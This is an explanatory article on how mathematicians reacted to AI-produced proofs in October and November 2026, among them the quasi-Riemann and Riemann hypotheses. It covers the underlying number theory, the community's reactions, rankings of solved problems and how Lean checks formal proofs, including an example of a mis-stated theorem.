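# How mathematicians reacted to the AI proofs of October and November 2026

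## The two releases and the Riemann hypothesis

Over about six weeks in the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann put forward this conjecture about prime numbers in 1859. On 6 October OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Both releases contain a version of the hypothesis. Mathematicians disagreed sharply about what to make of the results, and many of their disagreements depend on who did the work and how much of it anyone can read.

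### The zeta function and the primes

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. Primes look irregularly spaced up close, but over long stretches they thin out smoothly as numbers grow. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Summing this density up to some number x gives an estimate, called the logarithmic integral, of how many primes lie below x. Two mathematicians proved in 1896 that the ratio of the true count to the estimate tends to 1 as x grows. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how large the difference between the two can be, which that result does not settle.

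Riemann's tool was the zeta function. For any s greater than 1 it is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had already shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, which is why a sum over all whole numbers carries information about primes. Riemann let s be a complex number, one with a real part and an imaginary part, and extended the function to every complex number except 1. A zero is a value of s at which the function equals 0. There are zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call trivial because they are easy to find and matter little. Every other zero has a real part between 0 and 1, in a band called the critical strip. The two nearest the real axis are at about 1/2 ± 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2.

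Riemann also found a formula that links the zeros to the primes. It gives the exact count of primes up to x as a smooth main term plus a correction for each zero. Each correction is a wave. The imaginary part of the zero sets how fast the wave oscillates, and the real part sets how fast it grows. A zero with real part 0.9 would repeatedly throw the count off by roughly x to the power 0.9, however large x became. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so any zero to the left of the line has a partner to the right, which produces a larger error. If the hypothesis holds, all the nontrivial zeros are on the line, and the primes stay as close to the smooth estimate as the symmetry allows.

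There are 78,498 primes below 1,000,000, and the logarithmic integral gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate of the number of primes below x is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upward. At a million this bound is 1,000 × 13.8 / 25.1, or about 550, well above the actual error.

The primes below a million can be counted directly, but the guarantee matters for numbers too large for any such count. There are roughly 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰, and Schoenfeld's bound limits the estimate's error to less than 10⁵¹, so nearly the first half of its digits are correct.

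### The quasi-Riemann and generalized versions

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that, for some fixed number below 1, no zero has a real part above that number. Until October 2026 no one had proved this for any such number, not even 0.999999. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's release, describes the zero-free region known before then as a sliver along the edge of the strip that grows ever thinner as one moves up. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis with the number 7/8. By symmetry, this rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, a quarter of it in all.

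For primes, this means an error of at most roughly x to the power 7/8, a much looser bound than the full hypothesis gives. At a million, it allows an error of about 178,000, more than twice the number of primes there are, so it is useless at that scale. The bound becomes more useful as x grows. Below 10¹⁰⁰, leaving constants and logarithms aside, it guarantees about the first ten digits of the estimate, while the full hypothesis guarantees more than forty. Still, the result was a leap, because no strip of fixed width had been proved before. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

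The generalized Riemann hypothesis is stronger than the Riemann hypothesis. Multiplying the terms of the zeta sum by certain repeating patterns of coefficients gives functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The zeta function is the simplest of them, with every coefficient equal to 1. The generalized hypothesis is the same statement about zeros for every function in the family.

What the extra functions add is information about how primes divide among remainders. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Below a million, each of these endings has between 19,593 and 19,665 primes, which is remarkably even. The generalized hypothesis guarantees that the shares stay this even, with an error of roughly √x, for last digits and for remainders on division by any other fixed number. It also excludes Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1 that number theorists had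 spent decades working around because they could not rule them out. (OpenAI's October proof covers Dirichlet L-functions too, with the same 7/8, so it had already disposed of Siegel zeros.)

Over the past century mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". A proof of the hypothesis removes the "if". The practical gain is small. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller gave a fast test for whether a number is prime, and its correctness depended on the generalized hypothesis. But since 2002 there has been another fast test that depends on no hypothesis, and the randomized tests that computers use in practice were already quick. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the October result at "none". The result is interesting because of what it reveals about primes and because of the problem's standing. The Riemann hypothesis is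 one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

### The run-up

AI had been solving research problems for some months. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on the blog of the software company noze, reports that OpenAI's AI resolved the unit distance problem on 20 May. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that OpenAI stressed the solution came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system built for mathematics. On 19 July, Alpöge announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was false. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near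 each point, and the conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map must have an inverse that is also built from polynomials. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a map of three-dimensional space to itself that has a constant non-zero determinant but cannot be reversed. One such map disproves the conjecture, and checking it takes only algebra. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reported that others had verified the result by the next morning.

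On 1 August OpenAI followed with ten more results, 249 pages in all, each with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and is also on the Millennium list.

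In August there was also a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the share of nontrivial zeros that mathematicians can prove to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros would not settle the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and the exceptions could be rare enough to make up 0% of them. Scientific American quoted the number theorist James Maynard, who saw no pathway from any of these methods to the hypothesis itself. Anthropic said much the same about Claude's techniques. They seem to have been right about the methods, since the November proof took a different route, but it would have been wrong to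 infer that a proof was a long way off.

Few people had expected a resolution so soon. On Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, the projected date was 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, and in July it had been in the 2040s. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports these figures but warns that many forecasters do not keep their entries up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still much later than 2026.

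### The October release

OpenAI announced its October release in a short post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and put the 722 manuscripts in a public GitHub repository. It sorted them into 372 groups, one for each problem that the model had solved or made progress on. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

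Leech and colleagues counted claims of a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and claims of a solution to special cases for another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples like the one that disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Most are general proofs, which tend to be longer and harder to check by hand. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider that rate of repair normal for research at this level.

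Many readers were struck by how little effort each result had taken. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and OpenAI put the average computing time at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert that, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000 a result. These averages cover only the successes. If the model spent similar time on the problems it failed to solve, the cost per solved problem would be about ten times higher, which is still low compared with the cost of employing a mathematician for a year.

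Outsiders could not repeat the exercise because OpenAI had not released the model, which it said it was working to "responsibly release". The company published some details of its procedure, including summaries of the model's reasoning on ten problems. Leech and colleagues point out that the prompts are also available for only those ten.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the exception to much of this. OpenAI stated that the result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. It probably took more than a single prompt. The manuscript is 199 pages long and has a Lean proof. A second manuscript in the release proves a weaker zero-free strip, with a figure of 11/12 instead of 7/8. The main argument relies on human work, including techniques of the number theorist Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, which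 described the connection in *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. Leech and colleagues add that the manuscript describes its own contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

Other results in the release are nearly as striking but were harder to assess at first. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which is whether an algorithm exists that can determine, for any polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for solutions in whole numbers. The question was still open for fractions, and the model's 62-page proof gives the same answer. But the proof depends on new results in two other manuscripts from the release, and as of 10 October no one had confirmed either.

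### The November proof

Alpöge is a number theorist and junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows who works at Anthropic (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 20 November he posted a four-page note on his website with 17 million lines of Lean that prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which includes the Riemann hypothesis as a special case. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November researchers at Anthropic released a 76,000-line version.

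There was no paper, and the four pages tell how Alpöge and Claude found the proof and name some of its ideas, but no one could reconstruct the argument from them. Alpöge had Claude write a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which passed 250,000 pages. He thought it would be inappropriate to post something so unreadable, so he presented the argument only in Lean. He also admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. For at least a few days, nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

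Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarizes, runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge says he chose the direction and steered Claude to the right setting, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Outsiders cannot easily judge how much credit each deserves, and Alpöge is the only human witness to most of the work.

The central idea, as he describes it, adapts an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. In the 1940s, André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems, and Stepanov later found a simpler proof. He used an auxiliary function that vanishes many times at every solution, meaning that its first several derivatives vanish there too. The number of times it vanishes at a solution is called the multiplicity. A function of limited degree can vanish only a limited number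 of times in total, so a high multiplicity at each solution gives a good bound on the number of solutions.

It is hard to do the same with ordinary primes because multiplicity depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead use a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift takes the place of one more order of vanishing. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, the idea Alpöge singled out as enough to make colleagues fall out of their chairs. A chain of that length is enormous by the standards of the subject, and the same square root appears in the error the hypothesis allows.

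The October release also seems to have helped. The first entry in Alpöge's timeline is a determinant of Stepanov's type, dated 6 October, the day OpenAI posted its manuscripts. Alpöge wrote that he recognized one of OpenAI's arguments, about Siegel zeros, as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. He praised OpenAI's taste in including it even though a stronger result in the same release made it redundant. He therefore built on this argument rather than on OpenAI's main proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

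### Which result the news reports mean

OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October. Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis at Anthropic in November.

The distinction matters for reading the press coverage, including a report by NPR, the American public broadcaster, on how mathematicians reacted to an AI proof of a "century-old" hypothesis. NPR lists the report under 26 November, six days after Alpöge's release and more than seven weeks after OpenAI's, so it is most likely about the November proof. The phrase "century-old" is weaker evidence, because the Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old by then and journalists use the phrase loosely. The headline of Roytburg's article in July applied it to the Jacobian conjecture, which was 87. The text of NPR's report was not consulted, so the identification is inferred from the listing, and the people quoted are not named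 here.

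## The first reactions, from admiration to alarm

The best record of how mathematicians reacted to the October release is *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of their own short comments on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts. The blog's hosts began publishing comments from anyone who sent them in on 8 October, to capture the community's "gut feeling", and invited more contributions for another week. Each comment is signed with a name but no university or career stage, because the hosts wanted to show that everyone was in the same position.

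That was kind, but it makes the collection harder to use as evidence, because a reader cannot separate the students from the professors without looking up every name. The contributors had also heard of the call, felt strongly enough to write within days and were willing to sign their names. The last of these probably matters most. On 20 October the same blog ran an anonymous essay by a PhD student about who would become the next mathematicians. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut replied in *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), urging professors to read the essay because many students think the same way. If he is right, the signed comments are likely to understate how worried students were.

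Siobhan Roberts reported on mathematicians' reactions for The New York Times on 8 October, and The Straits Times in Singapore reprinted her article two days later as *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). According to the summary in Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), the technology site The Verge heard from more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words like "overwhelming" and "surreal". Reporters tend to call people with titles and print the strongest thing each one says, so mathematicians who had little reaction to the release were unlikely to appear in any of these sources.

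### Admiration

Much of the early praise was for one result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens wrote on Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, told Roberts that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics, and only people under 40 can win it. Leech and colleagues put at least three of the October results at that level.

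In the first two days, most people could admire only the statement of the theorem, since few would have had time to work through a 199-page manuscript. By 19 October human experts had unpacked the argument and the admiration had lasted, with one mathematician calling the proof's implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Roman Sauer had a more personal reason to be impressed, because he found one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335. Mathematicians, he wrote, commonly say that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them repeatedly. This one replaces a manifold, a curved space of any dimension, with a layered object that he builds using ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun about a large-scale notion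 of curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. Sauer found both papers in the solutions too, though he thought the two problems "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

Sauer's opinion deserves more weight than most first impressions, because he knew the tool better than almost anyone and was judging how the model had used it. The model did recombine existing work, which a common complaint holds is all that language models do. But by Sauer's account that is much of what mathematicians do too, and the model impressed him by finding uses for his technique, which he had been looking for himself. He concluded that mathematicians should not retreat to whatever still seems distinctively human about their work, since that would leave them a shrinking role. He wanted a much broader idea of what a mathematician is and does.

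### Surprise

Xiaolei Wu woke up in China on the last day of a national holiday to a phone full of messages with the same PDF attached. He turned to the group theory section, saw almost all the major open problems in his field, and had to ask where the file had come from.

One of them was the Boone–Higman conjecture, from the 1970s. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, and the same operation can often be written in many ways. For some groups, but not all, an algorithm can always tell whether two expressions stand for the same operation. The conjecture is that the groups with such an algorithm are exactly those that fit inside a simple group with a finite description. "Simple" means that the group cannot be broken down into smaller ones. Another problem was whether Thompson's group F is amenable, which roughly means that one can take averages over the whole group in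 a consistent way. The model's answer was no. Wu had tried many times to settle that question with ChatGPT and failed. He guessed that he had lacked the newest model or enough computing power.

Wu had expected AI to do this, but perhaps a year later, so only the timing surprised him. He was less surprised than one might expect of someone who had just seen most of his field's big questions answered overnight. AI had been solving well-known problems since the spring. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, published before the October release, already described reactions ranging from indifference to an existential crisis.

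Others were surprised by the answers themselves. Unitary transformations are the basic operations of a quantum computer, and some of them seem to need an astronomical number of steps. In 2007 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any given one quickly if it could consult the right table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Most experts expected that it could not. OpenAI's model proved that it can, but did not show how to construct the table efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) listed this among the results he planned to study first, and called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history. Leech and colleagues cite similar views from Lozano-Robledo and from Alpöge, who works for a competitor of OpenAI.

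### Grief and alarm

Aaronson's post also has the most vivid account of a personal loss. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns how well fast methods can approximate the answers to problems that are too hard to solve exactly. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. After OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, with a formal proof in Lean, the couple's nine-year-old son told his mother that she had been "cooked".

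Moshkovitz spent that night trying to read the manuscript. In texts to her husband she described it as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. She had to ask one of OpenAI's models to piece together basic claims that the model that wrote it had scattered across the paper. The proof uses a strange new code that she called "alien craziness", and she still suspected that a more natural proof existed. She also thought mathematics could become heavenly for people with creative ideas, if AI helped to check them and carry them out. Aaronson adds that she could feel vindicated, because she had always believed the conjecture when many of her colleagues did not. She expressed admiration, irritation, loss and hope within a day, so any grouping of these reactions applies to remarks more than to people.

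How seriously researchers took the release seems to have depended a good deal on whether it included problems they had worked on. The computer scientist Omer Reingold joked about this by adapting Martin Niemöller's lines about staying silent as the Nazis came for one group after another. Reingold had said nothing about Navier–Stokes because he never worked on it, "but when they came for RL vs. L I realized that things are serious". RL versus L is the question of whether random choices help a computer with very little memory. Reingold's best-known theorem is a major step towards the answer, and OpenAI's model resolved the question.

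Nicholas Williams was sad that the era when being able to solve problems set mathematicians apart seemed to be over, which he wrote is hard on those who like solving them. He added that mathematicians also work out which conjectures are worth making. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying in an October interview with the video channel Numberphile that mathematics is entering an "industrial era". Tao found something romantic in the earlier heroic age, when Andrew Wiles could work alone for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. He thought that exciting things were becoming possible, but also that "some things are being lost".

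Henry Bradford mainly felt "disorientation and bewilderment". He worried most about the next generation, fearing that bright young people would no longer have a reason to put in the years of effort it takes to contribute to mathematics. Experts in Roberts's report also expected graduate students to suffer most. This fear does not depend on how good or well written any one proof is, or on whether OpenAI behaved well.

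Henry Wilton worried about the problems themselves. At least a dozen on OpenAI's list mattered a lot to him. He argued that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that they give the field its structure, its long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He thought AI was always going to be a shock, but that releasing so many solutions at once was "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for". He also had several complaints about OpenAI's conduct.

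Dave Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, took this further in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026). He describes the long, frustrating work on examples and failed lemmas that leads up to the moment when the pieces fit. Now, he writes, anyone can find a nice open problem that a respected mathematician took the trouble to publicize, paste it into a chatbot with a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two. An open problem list has therefore become "a bullseye painted on your field". The title seems to allude to Liu Cixin's science-fiction novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilizations hide because any that reveal their position risk destruction. Mathematicians who thought this way would keep their best questions to themselves. That would hurt newcomers, who learn from published problems which questions matter in a field. The fear doesn't seem exaggerated, since OpenAI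 had just given its model thousands of published problems.

Aaronson was impatient with some of the alarm. On 9 October he responded to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had condemned the release, and to other critics. He called it "totally untenable" to hold that nobody should spoil mathematicians' fun by solving their problems with AI. In his view, anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, even a hated corporation. He saw no argument that holding back would serve the public, as opposed to mathematicians' careers, and no way to enforce it once anyone with a subscription has the same tools. He also wanted mathematicians to press AI companies hard to behave better.

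He is surely right that nobody owns an open problem. But Wilton objects mostly to the speed, and even if anyone may solve a problem, it may still have been unwise to publish answers to hundreds of them on one day. None of this answers Bradford's worry, which becomes more serious if the tools spread as quickly as Aaronson expects.

### Doubts about the value

Few of the people who went on record dismissed the results outright. In the online discussion, Wu noticed some people still saying that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important. He felt that he had "already passed that stage". His remark may be unfair to some of them, since 372 problems chosen from the literature will include minor ones, but an expert who rates a problem lower just after a machine has solved it is not a very reliable judge.

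Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. His example was the Fourier transform, which computers constantly use to break signals down into their frequencies. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about n · log n steps for n data points. OpenAI's model proved that a faster method exists, but it only lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, this would save less than a trillionth of the work, even if the new method had no overhead. The theorem is useless to an engineer, but it is important because it breaks a barrier that had stood for about 60 years.

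Aaronson answered that mathematics rarely produces benefits so directly. If mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 results, he had no doubt that they would find new uses for them, some of them practical. Williams considered human understanding the end goal of the whole subject, and Wilton expected it to take months just to check the proofs he cared about and begin to digest them. Both views were close to the argument that a proof is worth little until someone has read it, an argument that became much more urgent in November.

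### After 20 November

Kit Yates, a British mathematician and broadcaster, responded on the day Alpöge announced his proof. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) called it "Huge news, if true". Alpöge had written that he believed he had a proof, and Yates remarked that "believe" was a caveat, though a smaller one than it would have been a few years earlier. Yates dropped this caution after the next day's Lean certification. A week after the announcement, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) called the proof perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics.

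Yates also suggested that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37". In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many experts before it turned out to be brilliant. Yates means that people will look back on the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken them. The comparison fits the shock, but Go players could see Move 37 on the board and study it that evening. The nearest equivalent in the Riemann proof is probably Claude's suggestion of √X theta lifts, and few people could say in November why it works. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and one of the best-known advocates of Lean, told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

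The tone was different from October's. Mathematicians were awed by the event but expressed less of the detailed admiration that Sauer had, because there was no readable argument to admire. They also expressed less personal grief. The October release settled problems in most areas of mathematics, and people like Moshkovitz had spent years on many of those problems. Far fewer mathematicians had staked their careers on proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had a reputation for being out of reach. Mowshowitz mentions one exception, Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has a 940-page manuscript with a separate possible proof. A "hurried announcement" of it appeared on the day of Alpöge's release, although Masullo himself said the work was far from ready.

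People had also had six weeks to get used to the idea, and some sounded tired. On 24 November Aaronson, who does not much like alcohol, wrote about pouring himself a glass of wine and asked his readers, "These days, though, can you blame me?" He was reacting to a new proof rather than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Herbst (2026) explains in *167 Years, Then a Week* that Anthropic had released the new proof the night before, and that since the late 1970s computer scientists had treated the problem it solved as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in their field.

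The loudest alarm in November came from outside mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but might reach it through the same process. He expected the methods to work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. His fear was about what AI will do next and did not depend on how mathematicians felt about the proof.

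The reactions in the two months may have differed partly because different people were speaking. Yates and Buzzard in Britain and Aaronson in the United States are established academics with secure careers and large audiences. The October comments came from a wider group and showed the most worry about students. Students who were anxious in October had no obvious reason to feel better after 20 November.

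### Counting the solved problems

People who have just had a shock are not good judges of scale, so a count is a useful check on claims like "one of the biggest days in mathematical history". In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 December, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

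The recent total is also higher than the total for 1992 to 2025, which was at most 31 resolutions from the list, or less than one a year. That period included Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The recent six-month total is equivalent to 64 a year, about 70 times the earlier rate.

Ranking problems by mentions is useful here because nearly all the papers were written before anyone knew which problems AI would solve, so nobody could downgrade a problem afterwards, as the people in Wu's feeds were doing. But mentions measure how much mathematicians talk about a problem, which is only loosely related to how deep or difficult it is. Large fields publish more papers, so their problems score higher. A problem also needs a settled name before anyone can search for it, and some names are ambiguous, such as the Borel conjecture, which refers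 to unrelated problems in topology and set theory. Papers often mention the Riemann hypothesis because they assume it, without trying to prove it.

Two other weaknesses could make the recent jump look larger than it was. First, one proof can settle several related problems. Alpöge's theorem covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the original Riemann hypothesis and the question of Siegel zeros, so a list that enters these separately would count one achievement three times. Second, a problem that stayed open until 2026 had 30 more years to collect mentions as an open problem than one solved in the mid-1990s, so problems solved earlier may have dropped out of the top 100. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a jump from a record of four in a year to 32 in half a year. A reader could reasonably distrust the exact ratio and still believe that nothing like this had happened before.

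Another ranking, ProofAtlas's *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), does not count mentions. Instead, language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more, by criteria that include reach across fields, fame and practical impact. A statistical model then uses these comparisons to rank the top 500 from a pool of 1,273. Leech and colleagues found apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 (18%) in the October release, which came from one company on one day. This ranking is not fully independent of the one based on mentions, because fame is one of its criteria and the models learned what is famous largely from what people write. ProofAtlas warns that its list does not represent an expert consensus.

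Neither ranking can show how the change felt within a single field. ProofAtlas lists only two of its 500 problems under group theory, although it lists related ones under algebra or topology. Wu saw nearly every major problem in his area solved in one morning, which would barely change a count across all of mathematics. The figures also leave out anyone who works on a problem without a famous name.

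djbinder also tested a common way of playing down the results, which is that AI mainly finds counterexamples. The suspicion is natural, since a computer can search through enormous numbers of candidates and the Jacobian conjecture had fallen in just this way in July. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The share in the October release is almost the same, though the two samples overlap. The gap between a fifth and a quarter is small and could be chance. Still, if AI were mostly searching for exceptions, its share should be well above the human one, and it is slightly below.

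A subtler version of the doubt is that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to suit it, and people then marvel at those. This was plausible in October, because OpenAI's model had failed on most of the problems it tried. Yudkowsky argued that the Riemann hypothesis result settled the matter, because people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign more often than any other.

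## What a computer check of a proof establishes

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and as Maier notes, almost all are wrong. A few specialists normally read a serious attempt, which can take months or years. The November proof did not go through this stage. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in its 17 million lines of code on 21 November, a day after Alpöge posted it, although no member had read the code.

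Mathematicians accepted the proof Alpöge released even though they could not read it. On the day of that release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a proof that people could read, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on Masullo's draft. Within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil had heard from several readers who had used AI models to find problems in the argument.

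They could do this because a program checks every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid. People still have to make sure that the theorem states what it should and that the program checked the proof correctly, which is much less work but takes care. Kevin Buzzard had explained how to do this eight days before Alpöge's release, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), where he gave four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote. He was thinking of OpenAI's October release, but the Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria for the Riemann hypothesis.

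### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and the two are separate pieces of code. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces the language with the theorem that 2 equals 2. In full, it can look like this:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl
```

The name, `two_eq_two`, can be anything. The statement is the part between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof follows the `:=`. Here the proof is a single command, `rfl`, which proves that something equals itself. An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` instead. Lean then treats the theorem as if it had a proof, so the author can work on the rest of the file first.

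Longer proofs use commands that simplify expressions, search for arguments or apply theorems from Mathlib. The library has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). When someone compiles a file, Lean runs the commands to produce a fully detailed proof, and the kernel checks that every step follows from a fixed set of logical rules. The commands don't have to be reliable, and it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI chose them, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof they produce. Only the kernel has to be correct, and it is small enough for experts to examine closely.

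Until recently, few mathematicians used this kind of checking for their own research because writing formal proofs took so long. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, and the formal version of his proof took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

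### Whether the statement is right

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians have in mind. No program can check this. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean cannot establish whether the statement is the intended one.

This is easy to get wrong. For example, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) from another in Lean has to give a natural number. If the answer would otherwise be negative, Lean gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. *Natural numbers*, a page of Lean's official documentation, includes a one-word proof that 5 − 10 = 0.

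Suppose someone wants to state the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One reasonable way to put it is that, however large N is, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4. Squaring the difference saves having to say which prime is larger. In ordinary arithmetic this is correct, because two different primes greater than 2 are always at least 2 apart. In Lean it could look like this, where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and" and ℕ stands for the natural numbers:

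```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
  p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

This version is easy to prove. If N is 100, p = 101 and q = 1,009 work. These primes are 908 apart, but p is smaller, so in Lean p − q = 0, and 0² is at most 4. Any two primes above N will do if p is the smaller. The theorem therefore shows only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago.

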